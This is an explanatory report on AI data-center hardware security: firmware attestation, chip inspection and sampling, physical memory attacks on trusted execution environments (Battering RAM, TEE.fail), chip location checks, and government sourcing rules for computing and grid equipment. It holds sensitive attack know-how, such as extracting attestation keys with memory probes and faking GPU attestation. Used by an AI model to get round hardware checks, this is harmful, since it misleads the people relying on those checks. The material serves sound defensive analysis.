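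Many chips now follow a scheme called DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine). Details vary between makers, but a typical sequence has six steps:

1. At the factory, the chip receives a random secret, S0, that no other chip has.
2. When the chip starts, a small program in permanent memory calculates the hash of the first piece of firmware. It mixes this hash with S0 to get a new secret, S1, and then blocks all access to S0 until the next restart.
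3. The first piece of firmware does the same for the second, mixing S1 with the second piece's hash to get S2. It also derives a signing key from S1 and uses it to sign a certificate that contains the second piece's hash and public key. It erases S1 and its own signing key before handing over control.
4. The buyer's computer, called the verifier, sends the chip a random number that it has never used before.
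5. The chip returns its certificates and a signed reply that includes the random number. A standard called SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model) sets the format of this exchange, so that one verifier can question devices from many makers.
6. The verifier follows the signatures back to the chip maker's own key and checks that the random number is the one it sent. It then compares the hashes with reference values, the hashes of the firmware versions that the maker has approved.

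Suppose an intruder changes one byte in the second piece of firmware. The first piece is still intact, so it hashes the altered file and writes the result into the certificate. The check fails because the verifier doesn't find that hash among the reference values.

The altered firmware now controls the chip, but it cannot easily hide the change. To replace the certificate, it would need the signing key derived from S1, which is gone. A recording of an honest reply from last week would contain last week's random number instead of the current one. If the intruder alters the first piece of firmware instead, S1 changes, and the resulting key no longer matches the certificate the maker issued at the factory.

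The program in permanent memory is the root of trust, the part that the chain relies on but cannot check. Ruiloba Portilla notes that putting it in hardware makes it hard for an attacker to change, but also hard for the maker to fix when someone finds a bug. Designers therefore keep it as small as they can.

Attestation can also fail when nobody has tampered with the hardware, most often because someone installed an update and nobody added its hash to the reference list. An operator has to keep thousands of these values current to cover every BMC, GPU, network card and drive. It will be tempted to accept any firmware signed by the maker, but that would also allow old signed versions with known flaws.

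### Caliptra and NVIDIA's attestation service

For most of their history, the security blocks inside processors were trade secrets. In 2022, AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA announced Caliptra, an open design for a root of trust that chip makers can build into processors and accelerators. It performs the DICE steps and supports SPDM. Anyone can download the circuit design and firmware, so outside experts can look for mistakes before a chip goes into production. The buyer still has to trust the maker's claim that the finished chip contains the published design.

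NVIDIA gives each data center GPU, from the H100 onward, a private key at manufacture. To check a GPU, a customer sends it a random number and forwards the signed reply to NVIDIA's attestation service. The service checks the GPU's certificate, including whether NVIDIA has revoked it, compares the measurements in the reply with NVIDIA's reference values, and returns a signed verdict. Customers can also run the checking software on their own machines, but the certificates and reference values still come from NVIDIA.

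This check is a serious obstacle to fraudsters selling relabeled cards, because putting an older chip in a false H100 casing does not give it an H100 key. A buyer on the secondary market should ask for the check before paying. It will not reveal whether someone smuggled the card, since a smuggled H100 is genuine.

This arrangement requires the buyer to trust one company at every step, because NVIDIA designs the chip, issues its key, writes its firmware and decides which versions count as correct. If NVIDIA made a mistake, or a government forced it to add a hidden function, the resulting firmware would still have an approved hash and pass the check. Similarly, on a server that attests its BMC, AMI's flawed software would have matched its reference value until somebody removed that value from the list.

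Makers' keys can also be stolen. In 2023 a ransomware gang published private keys stolen from the Taiwanese computer maker MSI, including some for signing the startup firmware that Intel-based machines trust. MSI had fixed the matching public values in the hardware, so they were hard to change in machines already sold. The same problem can arise with attestation keys.

Independent review of a device's firmware provides a partial check. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that shares data center designs, runs a program called SAFE in which approved laboratories review firmware and publish a signed summary that includes the firmware's hash. A buyer can use the hash to check that a device is running the version a laboratory reviewed. The buyer still has to trust the reviewer to some extent in place of the maker, and the reviewer may miss problems but has less reason to hide them.

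Nor does attestation at startup cover later changes, such as those Eclypsium made to the weights of a running model.

### Looking inside the equipment

An inspector who doesn't want to rely on the maker's keys can open the server. The simplest method is to photograph its boards and compare them with those of a reference unit that the buyer trusts. Photographs and X-rays can reveal an added component, a reworked solder joint or a device between a memory module and its socket. Ideally, the reference unit comes from a different shipment bought under a different name.

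Looking inside a chip is much harder. *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (Puschner, Moos and colleagues, 2023) reports one of the few complete tests, on four chips from successive manufacturing generations (90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometers). The researchers could not alter finished chips, so one team made ten small changes to each chip's design file. The other team then had to find where the real chip differed from the file. It thinned each chip from the back, photographed the circuits with an electron microscope and used software to compare the pictures with the design.

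The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes. The three they missed were all on the 28-nanometer chip, the most advanced one. The software also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the ready-made logic gates that designers use to build a chip.

This result is encouraging for small or older chips, such as the ones in BMCs and power controllers, but less so for accelerators. The 28-nanometer generation dates from around 2011, and the features of a current GPU are far smaller. One in every 3,000 cells was also falsely flagged. At that rate, a person would have to examine more than 300,000 places on a chip with a billion cells. Better images and software would lower that number, but it would have to fall a long way.

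The inspector also needs the design file, which the chip's designer regards as one of its most valuable secrets. NVIDIA could use this method to check whether its foundry built what it ordered, but a data center operator who buys NVIDIA's chips would need NVIDIA's cooperation to use it.

Some alterations are hard to see even with a microscope. Transistors work because the maker adds tiny amounts of other elements, called dopants, to the silicon. An attacker can change the dopants in a few transistors to fix a gate's output at one value without changing its wires or shapes. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) describes finding such changes by microscope as possible in theory but extremely difficult in practice, especially in large modern designs. It also cites an estimate that good images of a chip's contact layer cost 16 times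 as much as images of a metal layer. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) examines whether the standard cells themselves might let an attacker invert a gate without a visible trace.

X-rays can now resolve finer detail than the 2023 study needed. Aidukas, Phillips and colleagues (2024) used a Swiss particle accelerator to image a sample from a modern commercial processor at a resolution of four nanometers. But the sample was only a few micrometers across, and a large GPU die covers about 800 square millimeters. The technique could settle a dispute about one suspicious spot on a chip, but it is far from practical for scanning a shipment.

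Cheaper methods leave the chip working. Silicon is transparent to infrared light, so a camera can photograph a chip's larger structures from the back. The engineer Andrew "bunnie" Huang (2023) showed how to do this with modest equipment. The image is too coarse to reveal a changed gate, but it can expose a completely different chip under a false label.

An inspector can also compare a chip's power use or other side effects with those of a trusted copy. According to the 2015 paper, the smallest added circuits this method can detect are roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller than the whole design. NVIDIA's Blackwell GPU has 208 billion transistors, so an addition of fewer than about 20 million would go undetected, and a useful backdoor could be thousands of times smaller than that.

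*COVERT* (2026) describes another method, for buyers of off-the-shelf hardware. It uses statistical tests to activate events inside the processor that might set off a hidden circuit. An attacker can get past tests of this kind by choosing a trigger so unusual that testers are unlikely to hit it by chance.

### How many servers to open

Nobody can take apart every server in a large order, so the inspector must choose a sample. Suppose a site receives N servers, of which K have an alteration, and the inspector opens n of them at random. Each altered server has a chance of n/N of being in the sample and escapes with a chance of 1 − n/N. The chance that all K escape is about (1 − n/N)^K, so the chance of catching at least one is about

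1 − (1 − n/N)^K

If 10 of 10,000 servers were altered, an inspector who opens 300 at random has about a 26 percent chance (1 − 0.97^10) of opening at least one of the altered ones. For a 95 percent chance, the inspector would have to open roughly 2,600. That number depends heavily on how many servers the attacker altered.

| Altered servers among 10,000 | Inspections for a 95% chance of finding one |
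|---|---|
| 1 | 9,500 |
| 10 | about 2,600 |
| 100 | about 300 |
| 1,000 | about 30 |

A clean sample of 300 servers is therefore good evidence that a dishonest supplier did not swap parts in one of every hundred, but a sample that size could easily miss an intelligence service's changes to just ten servers.

The formula holds only if the inspector notices every alteration in an opened server. If the inspector notices only a share d of them, n/N becomes d × n/N. At the detection rate from the imaging study (37 out of 40), the chance of detection with 300 inspections falls only slightly, to about 25 percent. At a rate of one half, it falls to 14 percent, and a 95 percent chance requires about 5,200 inspections. At a rate of one quarter, even opening all 10,000 servers would give slightly less than a 95 percent chance.

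Some inspections, such as imaging a chip under a microscope, also destroy the part, so an inspector can never use them to clear a whole shipment. If an accelerator costs $30,000, an assumed round figure, imaging 300 of them destroys $9 million of hardware, and imaging 2,600 destroys $78 million, a quarter of the order. A sample of 300 would contain on average 0.3 of the ten altered units, so even if the inspector found one, about nine would remain in service, and the owner would not know which ones.

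A weak check on every server can therefore be better than a perfect check on a few. Suppose a quick look at each board catches an alteration only 30 percent of the time. Applied to all 10,000 servers, it has a 97 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten altered servers (1 − 0.7^10), a better chance than 2,600 flawless inspections would give. The 97 percent figure holds only if the misses are independent. If the attacker used the same trick on all ten servers and a quick look can't detect it, the check will miss all ten.

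Destructive imaging makes more sense when the suspected alteration is in the chip's own circuits. A foundry prints chips from a set of masks, so a change to the masks appears in every chip printed from them. K is then close to N, and destroying one or two chips can be enough to check thousands. A foundry could make a second mask set for a few special wafers, but for advanced chips that would cost millions of dollars and involve many people. For boards that someone may have intercepted in transit, the inspector should spend the money on nondestructive checks of as many units as possible.

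The calculation is valid only if the supplier does not choose the servers for inspection and nobody can predict which ones the inspector will pick.

### What a probe on the memory can do

Attestation is reliable only while its keys stay secret, and in autumn 2025 two research teams showed how someone with physical access to the machine could get around that secrecy. Both attacked trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that encrypt a program's memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. Cloud companies sell this protection to customers who don't want to have to trust them, and those customers use attestation to confirm that it is on.

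In *Battering RAM*, De Meulemeester, Oswald and colleagues (2025) built a small circuit board for about $50 that sits between the processor and a DDR4 memory module. The board behaves normally while the machine starts and passes the checks. When a switch is flipped, it sends the processor's requests to the wrong addresses, which lets the attacker substitute old encrypted data for new. The team could read and write protected memory on Intel's SGX, and could make a virtual machine with a backdoor pass as genuine on AMD's SEV-SNP.

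Newer servers use DDR5 memory, which runs too fast for that board. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2025) instead used equipment costing less than $1,000 to record the encrypted traffic between the processor and its DDR5 memory without altering it. Intel's and AMD's processors encrypt the same data at the same address the same way every time, so repeated patterns leak information. By recording the traffic while the processor made a digital signature, the researchers worked out the secret signing key.

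With an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine, the researchers could sign statements for a machine with no protection. The attack also affected NVIDIA's GPUs, because the GPU's attestation was not firmly tied to the processor beside it. An attacker could show the customer a real GPU's signed report and then run the customer's model on an unprotected GPU. The researchers did not have to break the GPU or tap its memory, which is inside the same package as the chip.

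The makers did not dispute the results. AMD replied that SEV-SNP does not promise to stop physical attacks and that it had no plans to mitigate them. Intel also considers physical attacks out of scope. NVIDIA told reporters that physical controls, together with protections such as Intel's, reduce the risk to its GPUs. These answers fit Ruiloba Portilla's general warning that makers do not usually design commercial versions of these technologies to withstand a well-resourced attacker with physical access.

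A firmware update cannot fully repair the weakness, because it lies in how the processor encrypts memory. The hardware would have to encrypt the same data differently each time and detect when someone replays old data. Early versions of Intel's SGX did both, but only for a small area of memory. Intel dropped both features when it extended the protection to whole servers, where the extra checks would have been too slow.

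How much this matters depends on who controls the building. An operator checking its own new servers mainly needs to find out whether anyone else had access to them earlier. A tenant renting GPUs faces more risk because the landlord's staff can reach the memory slots. The risk is greatest for a government checking a foreign operator remotely, because the operator owns the machine and can spend months on an attack.

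Attestation and physical inspection cover some of each other's gaps. A probe on a memory slot defeats the attestation signature, but anyone who opens the case can see it. Comparing hashes exposes altered firmware, which a technician cannot see. A site that seals its servers after inspection, films the aisles and then relies on attestation from day to day is much harder to fool than one that uses either method alone. However, the seal does not protect against the use of a key that someone extracted before the server arrived.

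### Estimating where a chip is

The same keys can help to show where a chip is. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip a fresh random number and times the signed reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometers away. A chip in Shanghai could not pass as one in Singapore, because its reply to a server in Singapore, some 3,800 kilometers away, would take at least 38 milliseconds. A slow reply doesn't prove the chip is far away, since networks add delays. A smuggler with an extracted key could also answer from Singapore for a chip that had left. Ruiloba Portilla counted chip location among the unsolved problems in 2025, while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for such checks, points to working prototypes on NVIDIA's H100. The US Chip Security Act would require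 exporters to use this or another method to detect diverted chips. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported that the act was not law as of December 9, 2026, but that the House's final version of the annual defense bill included it and Congress was on track to pass that bill within days.

The June draft of the measure, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), would have let the Commerce Department choose the method. Besides location signals, it allowed on-site audits and declarations by a reliable company that all its chips are accounted for. It gave the department one year to impose the requirement and did not direct it to demand a kill switch or physical changes to chips. It also exempted chips inside the United States, so an American site would have gained no new check on its own equipment. The Semiconductor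 Industry Association called the bill's tracking mandates "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says NVIDIA's representatives told him privately that the company could carry them out, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the version a House committee passed in March calls for "periodic" audits rather than random ones, so an owner who knows the date can move chips before the auditors arrive.

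## Which sourcing rules have governments imposed on computing and power equipment?

Few owners can inspect their hardware closely enough to rule out a planted part, so governments worried about sabotage mostly regulate suppliers. Their rules depend on where the equipment was made, who controls the manufacturer, or evidence about the product, such as a firmware review.

These tests can give different results for similar machines. If a German company builds a battery inverter in Germany, the inverter fails the US rule on country of production but would pass a rule about Chinese control. If a Chinese company builds one in Ohio, mostly from American parts, the results are reversed. Neither rule requires a firmware inspection.

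| Rule | Main test | Who must comply | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 889 (US) | Control: five named companies | Federal agencies and their contractors | In force since 2019 and 2020 |
| Section 5949 (US) | Control: three named chip makers | Federal agencies and their suppliers | Law, but the ban starts on December 23, 2027 |
| Section 1513 (US) | Evidence about the product and the site | The Defense Department's AI contractors | Law, but binding only through contract terms |
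| Commerce Department's technology powers (US) | Control by a foreign adversary | Anyone under US jurisdiction | In force, with no data center rule as of August 2026 |
| FCC Covered List, company entries (US) | Control: named companies | Makers and sellers of electronic devices | In force |
| FCC Covered List, category entries (US) | Country of production | Makers and sellers of electronic devices | In force for routers, inverters and some other products |
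| Executive Order 14421 (US) | Production abroad and control, plus a finding of risk | Buyers and sellers of grid equipment | In force, with detailed rules due by December 24, 2026 |
| Limits on foreign AI chips (China) | Country | State-funded data centers | Reported in November 2025, text not public |
| Cybersecurity Act revision (EU) | Control, judged by country | Operators in critical sectors | Proposal |

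### When the government is the customer

The oldest US rules in the table apply only to federal purchasing. Section 889 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2019 names Huawei and ZTE, which make telecommunications equipment, and Hikvision, Dahua and Hytera, which make cameras and radios. It has barred federal agencies from buying the equipment it covers since August 13, 2019. Since August 13, 2020, it has also barred them, with some exceptions, from contracting with companies that use such equipment in their own business. A cloud company with Hikvision cameras on its perimeter fence could lose federal contracts even if that building holds no agency's data.

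Starting December 23, 2027, Section 5949 of the act for fiscal year 2023 will similarly stop agencies from buying electronics that contain chips made by SMIC, a foundry, or by CXMT or YMTC, which make memory. A server maker may not know who made the flash memory in a drive it bought from another firm, so suppliers will need detailed parts lists to identify the manufacturer.

Section 1513 of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2026, which names no country or company, directs the Defense Department to write a security framework for the AI systems it buys. The framework has to cover physical security, theft, tampering and supply chain risks such as counterfeit parts. It would apply to companies that develop or host AI for the department. Congress asked for a progress report by June 2026, but contractors have to comply only once the department puts the requirements into their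 contracts.

These sections apply only to sites with federal business. They still have a wide reach, because the largest cloud companies sell to the government and may find it simpler to buy the same equipment for every building.

### How the FCC became the gatekeeper

The US Commerce Department has much broader powers. A May 2019 executive order lets it prohibit Americans from buying, importing or using information technology from companies controlled by a foreign adversary. Law360's *How FCC Covered List Blitz Is Sidelining Commerce Dept* (2026) recounts how the department used these powers against the Russian antivirus firm Kaspersky in June 2024 and against Chinese and Russian technology in connected cars in January 2025. In late 2024, the department gave notice that it might regulate data center products. It imposed no new restrictions from the start of the second Trump administration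 to August 2026, when the article appeared.

Morgan Lewis' *FCC Adds New Foreign-Made Consumer Routers, Signaling the Administration's Shifting ICTS Approach* (2026) describes an apparent shift in policy, with the Covered List of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, taking the place of the Commerce Department's powers.

The List works because almost every digital device gives off some radio energy, even one with no antenna. Most such devices need an FCC authorization before anyone may import or sell them in the United States. Goel, Inman and colleagues (2026), in *Tip of the Spear*, explain the procedure, which has roughly five steps:

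1. A national security agency, or a group of agencies that the White House convenes, determines that some equipment poses an unacceptable risk.
2. The FCC adds the equipment to the List, usually on the next business day. It does not re-examine the finding.
3. New models of that equipment can no longer get an authorization.
4. Models that already have one stay on the market, and their owners may keep using them.
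5. A maker can ask the Defense Department (which the administration calls the Department of War) or the Department of Homeland Security for a Conditional Approval, which exempts its product.

Until late 2025, the equipment entries on the List named companies, such as Huawei. Since then the FCC has added whole categories of foreign-made products: drones in December 2025, routers in March 2026, and power inverters and advanced robots in July 2026. These categories cover products made in Germany or Japan as well as those made in China, although Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026) calls China the widely understood target.

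The router entry of March 23, 2026, covers only consumer-grade devices that are intended mainly for homes and that customers can install themselves, a definition the FCC took from a NIST report. It therefore excludes the big switches and routers in an AI data center. A company can buy a new data center switch from a Taiwanese factory without waiting for the Conditional Approval that a newly designed home router from the same factory may need.

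On June 26, 2026, the FCC tightened the company entries by barring the import and sale of older models that it had authorized before it listed their makers. The ban covers equipment added to the List in 2024 or earlier, and owners may keep using what they have. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that supports such restrictions, says in *FCC Introduces New Bans on Chinese-Produced Equipment Linked to Cyber Risks* (2026) that the change closed a loophole.

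A component rule followed on October 13. Wherever a device is assembled, the FCC now won't authorize it if it contains a "logic-bearing" component (roughly, a chip that processes data) from a company named on the List, provided the List would also bar that company from selling the finished device. According to *Covered List Roundup*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, the FCC used the rule within days to keep two products off the market because they contained chips from Huawei's subsidiary HiSilicon. Wiley also notes that there is no central list of the companies whose components trigger the ban. The component rule matters more to buyers than the router entry, because an American brand name doesn't exempt a device from it.

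AI companies had most reason to worry about optical transceivers, which turn electrical signals into light so that servers can exchange data over fiber. A large site needs many of them. *FCC optics ban would hit US hyperscalers, Counterpoint says* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported in August 2026 that the FCC was drafting a ban on Chinese transceivers and that Chinese firms make two thirds of the world's supply. On September 14, Kwon (2026) reported on the Korean news site iNews24, citing the South China Morning Post, that the final version of the FCC's new authorization rules left transceivers out. The FCC could still add them later with almost no warning.

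The FCC's use of these powers may not survive in court. Law360 reports that many observers think the agency is exceeding its authority, and that a House committee that favors tough action described the FCC as exploring "the outer limits of its authority". But a challenge would take time. Goel and colleagues explain that an FCC bureau makes the additions, and that the agency has argued in court that companies must ask the full commission to review them before suing.

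### The inverters with unexplained radios

An inverter turns direct current from batteries or solar panels into the alternating current the grid uses. Modern inverters are connected to the internet so owners and makers can monitor and update them. Switching off enough of them at once could destabilize the grid.

In May 2025, Reuters reported that US experts who take grid equipment apart had found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some Chinese inverters and batteries. Such a device could let an outsider bypass the owner's firewall. The report relied on two unnamed people and did not name the manufacturers or establish how many machines were affected. The US Department of Energy (DOE) did not confirm the finding, but told Reuters that buyers need to know about undocumented functions even though these may have no malicious purpose. Later that summer, the Federal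 Highway Administration warned about hidden radios in the inverters and batteries of solar-powered roadside equipment. The warning gave the claim some official backing but did not provide a device that others could examine.

Like the evidence for the spy chips Bloomberg described in 2018, this evidence comes from anonymous sources, with no published photograph or teardown. It is somewhat stronger, because government agencies have repeated the claim and no company has produced an investigation that contradicts it. Undocumented radios can also be innocent, since a maker may use one circuit board in several products and leave an unneeded modem on it. Someone quite likely found undocumented parts, but nobody has shown publicly that they were meant for sabotage.

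A better-documented incident involved no hidden parts. In November 2024, some owners of inverters made by the Chinese company Deye found that the machines had stopped working and displayed a message saying they were not approved for use where they were installed. The cause appears to have been a commercial dispute between Deye and its American partner, Sol-Ark. A manufacturer with a normal update channel can evidently disable equipment on another continent, so removing hidden radios would leave much of the danger in place.

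### The inverter entry and how it shrank

The FCC added foreign-produced inverters to the Covered List on July 28, 2026. The first definition covered devices that turn direct current into alternating current and contain parts for remote communication or monitoring. It was broad enough to include a lot of ordinary equipment, possibly including a UPS with a network card.

Three weeks later the FCC replaced the definition. The FCC (2026) notice of August 20 covers an inverter only if it is utility-interactive, meaning it is designed to run in parallel with the grid and sometimes deliver power to it. The inverter must also contain, or be able to accept, a part for remote communication, control or monitoring. The Defense Department reasoned that an inverter that cannot connect to the grid can cause only local damage. The new text was stricter in making clear that wired connections such as Ethernet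 count as well as wireless ones.

The FCC also changed what "foreign-produced" means. An inverter does not count as foreign-produced if it qualifies for a US tax credit for domestic manufacturing, or if its maker builds it in the United States and domestic parts make up more than 65 percent of its total component cost (75 percent from 2029). The tax credit bars material assistance from certain foreign entities, so a rule otherwise based on geography now depends partly on who controls the supplier.

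The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine concludes that ordinary UPS units and similar equipment inside a data center are now less likely to be covered. Existing inverter models stay on the market, and a waiver allows software and firmware updates for them until at least January 1, 2029. Without the waiver, the rule might have stopped makers from fixing security flaws in equipment the government considers dangerous.

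### Executive Order 14421

On August 26, 2026, President Trump signed an executive order on equipment for the bulk-power system, the power plants and high-voltage networks that supply whole regions. Its current number is 14421, as shown in the Federal Register's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026). The White House's copy is numbered 14420, and law firms have used both numbers.

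News reports often call the order a ban, but it prohibits a purchase, import, transfer or installation only if all of these conditions hold:

- The equipment is foreign-produced, meaning "not manufactured, produced, or assembled in the United States", and a foreign country or citizen has some interest in the deal.
- The parties initiated the deal after August 26, 2026.
- The equipment, or an associated part, program, service or remote connection, comes from someone whom a "Covered Foreign Entity" owns or controls, or who is under its jurisdiction.
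- The Secretary of Energy, after consulting other departments, finds that the deal poses an undue risk of sabotage, supply disruption or catastrophic damage, or an unacceptable risk to national security.

Covered Foreign Entities are countries under a US arms embargo or a related sanctions regime, the people and companies they control, and any others the Secretary adds. Bonner (2026), in *Trump bulk power equipment ban sparks industry pushback*, counts 24 such countries, of which China matters most.

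The first condition may leave a gap. Its literal wording exempts a transformer that a Chinese-controlled company assembles in the United States, even if the transformer's monitoring software comes from China. DOE could try to close this gap through its rules. Latitude Media's *Three questions left open by Trump's bulk power executive order* raises the related question of Chinese manufacturers that operate in countries the order doesn't target. Those manufacturers are easier to cover because the order's criteria include who controls the company, not only where its factory is.

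Experts also disagree about whether the order is in effect. Bonner says it is not yet. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warns that it took effect at once and that DOE can rule on individual deals before it publishes general rules. The order's text supports the law firm's reading, although nothing is prohibited until the Secretary makes the findings. A buyer therefore risks ordering a transformer in October that becomes illegal to install in January. The order does not define "initiated", so it is unclear whether a delivery under an older contract could be prohibited.

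The order's equipment list includes substation transformers, grid-connected inverters, battery storage, high-voltage circuit breakers, turbines and industrial control systems, as well as backup generators and UPS systems "supporting critical infrastructure". The definition limits the whole list to items used in the bulk-power system's substations, control rooms and generating stations, and a UPS in a data hall is in none of those places. The order also excludes local distribution facilities and items with broader uses unrelated to its security concerns. Davis Wright Tremaine still thinks a data center's UPS, batteries and inverters may raise direct questions under the order. A site that builds its own power plant, as some AI developers now do, has more reason for concern than one that only draws from the grid.

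The boundary of the grid is also hard to define. The order includes transmission lines of 69 kV or more, while US grid reliability standards generally start at 100 kV. It is unclear whether the 69 kV threshold applies to anything except lines.

After making the same findings, DOE can also require owners to identify, isolate, monitor, disconnect or remove equipment that is already installed. It must first consider reliability, safety and whether secure replacements are available. Clifford Chance's *US power grid supply chain restrictions* (2026) notes that the order does not specify whether owners would receive compensation or extra time to meet federal deadlines.

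### What happened to the 2020 order

President Trump declared a similar emergency in May 2020 and moved to restrict imports of grid equipment from foreign adversaries, as Morgan Lewis' *President Orders Restrictions on Import and Use of Foreign Power Equipment* (2020) describes. Norton Rose Fulbright's *Trump Bans More Power Equipment* says the order was unclear about what was illegal and that the government never fully implemented it. Utilities spent months unsure which purchases were allowed. DOE issued one prohibition order in December 2020, and the Biden administration suspended it in 2021 to review the whole subject.

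According to McGuireWoods' *DOE Issues Request for Information on Securing U.S. Bulk-Power System* (2026), DOE began this time by requesting comments, due by about October 9, on which equipment to include, how to trace foreign ownership through several layers of suppliers, how to judge risk, how to approve trustworthy vendors in advance, and what compliance would cost. The rules are due by December 24, 2026, and recommendations for federal purchasing by about February 22, 2027.

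Bonner reports that Norton Rose Fulbright sees possibilities ranging from a list of approved vendors or a licensing system to orders to remove equipment already in service. A list of approved vendors would disrupt construction schedules the least, because buyers could check it before signing a contract. It would also favor large, established makers that can afford to apply.

### China and the European Union

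Chinese officials make the same accusation about American chips. On July 31, 2025, China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip NVIDIA had designed to comply with US export controls. The regulator cited calls by US lawmakers for chips that report their location, the idea behind the Chip Security Act. NVIDIA denied that its chips contain backdoors or kill switches. The regulator published no technical evidence, so its case is weaker than the one against Chinese inverters. Its concern about future chips had some basis, however, because Congress was considering a location-reporting requirement.

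In November 2025, Reuters reported that Beijing had told new data centers with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 percent complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel plans to buy them, and officials would decide on more advanced projects case by case. Reuters relied on unnamed sources, and the government had not published the guidance. The reported rule depends only on a chip's national origin, and it helps Chinese chip makers as well as security.

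The European Commission proposed revising the EU's Cybersecurity Act in January 2026. Under the proposal, the Commission could designate a country as a cybersecurity concern, and suppliers based in that country or under its control could then become "high-risk". The EU could exclude them from important equipment in 18 critical sectors, including digital infrastructure and energy. Mobile network operators would have 36 months to remove high-risk suppliers' equipment from key parts of their networks. The proposal has no legal force until the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text.

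The European design requires a risk assessment after a country is designated and before its companies are excluded. The US government can move faster. The FCC's new definition came one day after the Defense Department's second finding on inverters. But that speed is probably part of why the FCC had to replace its first definition within a month.

### One campus's equipment list

Suppose a private American company is equipping a new AI campus in Texas in December 2026. Its accelerator servers come from Taiwan and have drives with YMTC flash memory. Its network switches carry an American brand but are made in China. The 230 kV transformer, the battery inverter and the UPS in the data hall come from Chinese companies that are not on any US list. The inverter is a new model with an Ethernet port, and its maker has no Conditional Approval.

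| Equipment | FCC Covered List | Executive Order 14421 | Federal purchasing bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator server | Missed | Missed | Caught from December 2027 if an agency buys it |
| Network switch | Missed: not a consumer router | Missed | Missed, unless it contains a named company's parts |
| 230 kV transformer | Missed | Probably in scope, but legal until DOE makes its findings | Missed |
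| Battery inverter | Caught if it can deliver power to the grid | Unclear: depends on how the battery connects to the grid | Missed |
| UPS in the hall | Probably missed | Unclear, probably missed | Missed |

Of the five items, only the inverter is clearly illegal to import today, though that depends on its design. If the battery supplies only the campus and never the grid, the company could argue that the inverter is not utility-interactive.

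Small changes to the facts reverse the results. If the Chinese inverter were a model that the FCC had authorized before July 28, the company could import it. A newly designed German inverter with the same port would be barred until it received a Conditional Approval, but DOE's restrictions would not apply to it unless some part of it or its software came from a covered country. Those restrictions would not apply to a Korean transformer either, though they could if it had a Chinese monitoring unit. If Huawei had made the switch, the FCC's entry for the company would bar it, and the campus operator could lose federal contracts for using it.

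A Chinese UPS might count as a utility-interactive inverter if it can send power to the grid. Some data centers now need this feature because they use their UPS batteries to sell services to the grid.

The utility may choose the transformer, and Davis Wright Tremaine advises developers to find out who selects the substation equipment and who pays if DOE later forbids it.

The accelerator server is the most valuable machine on the list and holds the model weights, but these rules barely apply to it when the customer is private. That makes some sense for governments, since the owner bears most of the loss from a hacked server, while thousands of hacked inverters could black out a city. As a result, a campus operator could comply with every rule and still know little about the equipment that matters most to it.

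### Cost, delay and the lack of alternatives

CCIA (2026), a trade group whose members include large technology companies, estimates that the FCC's 2026 actions could cost $5.3 billion over five years, or about $7.7 billion if the agency adopts further rules it has proposed. CCIA's policy site, Project DISCO, puts the cost of the restrictions on place of manufacture at about $4.4 billion. CCIA has an interest in a high estimate, but even $5.3 billion is only about $1 billion a year nationwide, which is small compared with the cost of the Abilene campus.

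The cost of the grid order depends on rules that DOE hasn't published. One person interviewed by Deseret News (2026) expects no effect on electricity rates if DOE limits the rules to the inverters that control wind, solar and batteries. The same article reports that the utility Rocky Mountain Power does not expect higher rates, because it began removing risky foreign equipment years ago.

A more serious objection is that the order could delay construction. A campus that lacks one transformer may have to leave thousands of accelerators idle, and large transformers were already slow to arrive before the order. *Trump grid order likely to cause energy storage delays, cancellations* (Martucci, 2026) reports that BloombergNEF, a research firm, expects the order to delay or cancel energy storage projects. Supporters can reply that DOE may license individual deals and approve vendors in advance.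 But DOE must consider the availability of replacements only for equipment that is already installed, so it can block a new purchase without considering it.

Utility Dive's *Trump declares emergency, moves to block some foreign-made equipment from grid* (2026) cites the International Energy Agency's finding that China makes 80 percent or more of some grid equipment, including lithium-ion battery cells. The order treats this dependence as a danger in its own right, because a trade dispute could cut off the supply. That is a good reason to build up other suppliers, but a weaker one for a sudden ban, which would cause the shortage it is supposed to prevent. The decision to leave transceivers out of the FCC's new rules suggests that officials recognize this distinction when the rules would affect AI companies.

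### Is this protectionism?

Parts of the FCC's program look like industrial policy. Wiley reports that applicants for a Conditional Approval must commit to a plan for moving production to the United States. Meeting that condition does little to show whether the product is safe now. The 65 percent threshold for domestic parts also comes from government purchasing rules written to favor American manufacturers. Project DISCO objects that equipment from a close ally does not pose the same danger as equipment from an adversary.

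In October, Neenan (2026) reported in *Carr Defends Covered List Expansions* that the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, has defended the additions. In its findings on inverters, the Defense Department named supply disruption as a danger alongside hacking. A factory in an allied country can also close or lose its shipping route. But if the aim is a secure supply, a stockpile or several suppliers in different allied countries might achieve it more cheaply than a ban on all allied suppliers.

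FDD's *Protecting Against National Security Threats to the Communications Supply Chain* (2026) argues that the government still isn't strict enough, because companies already listed as threats remain embedded in American supply chains. Since this argument is about listed companies, it supports the component rule better than it supports a ban on German inverters.

### Origin as a substitute for safety

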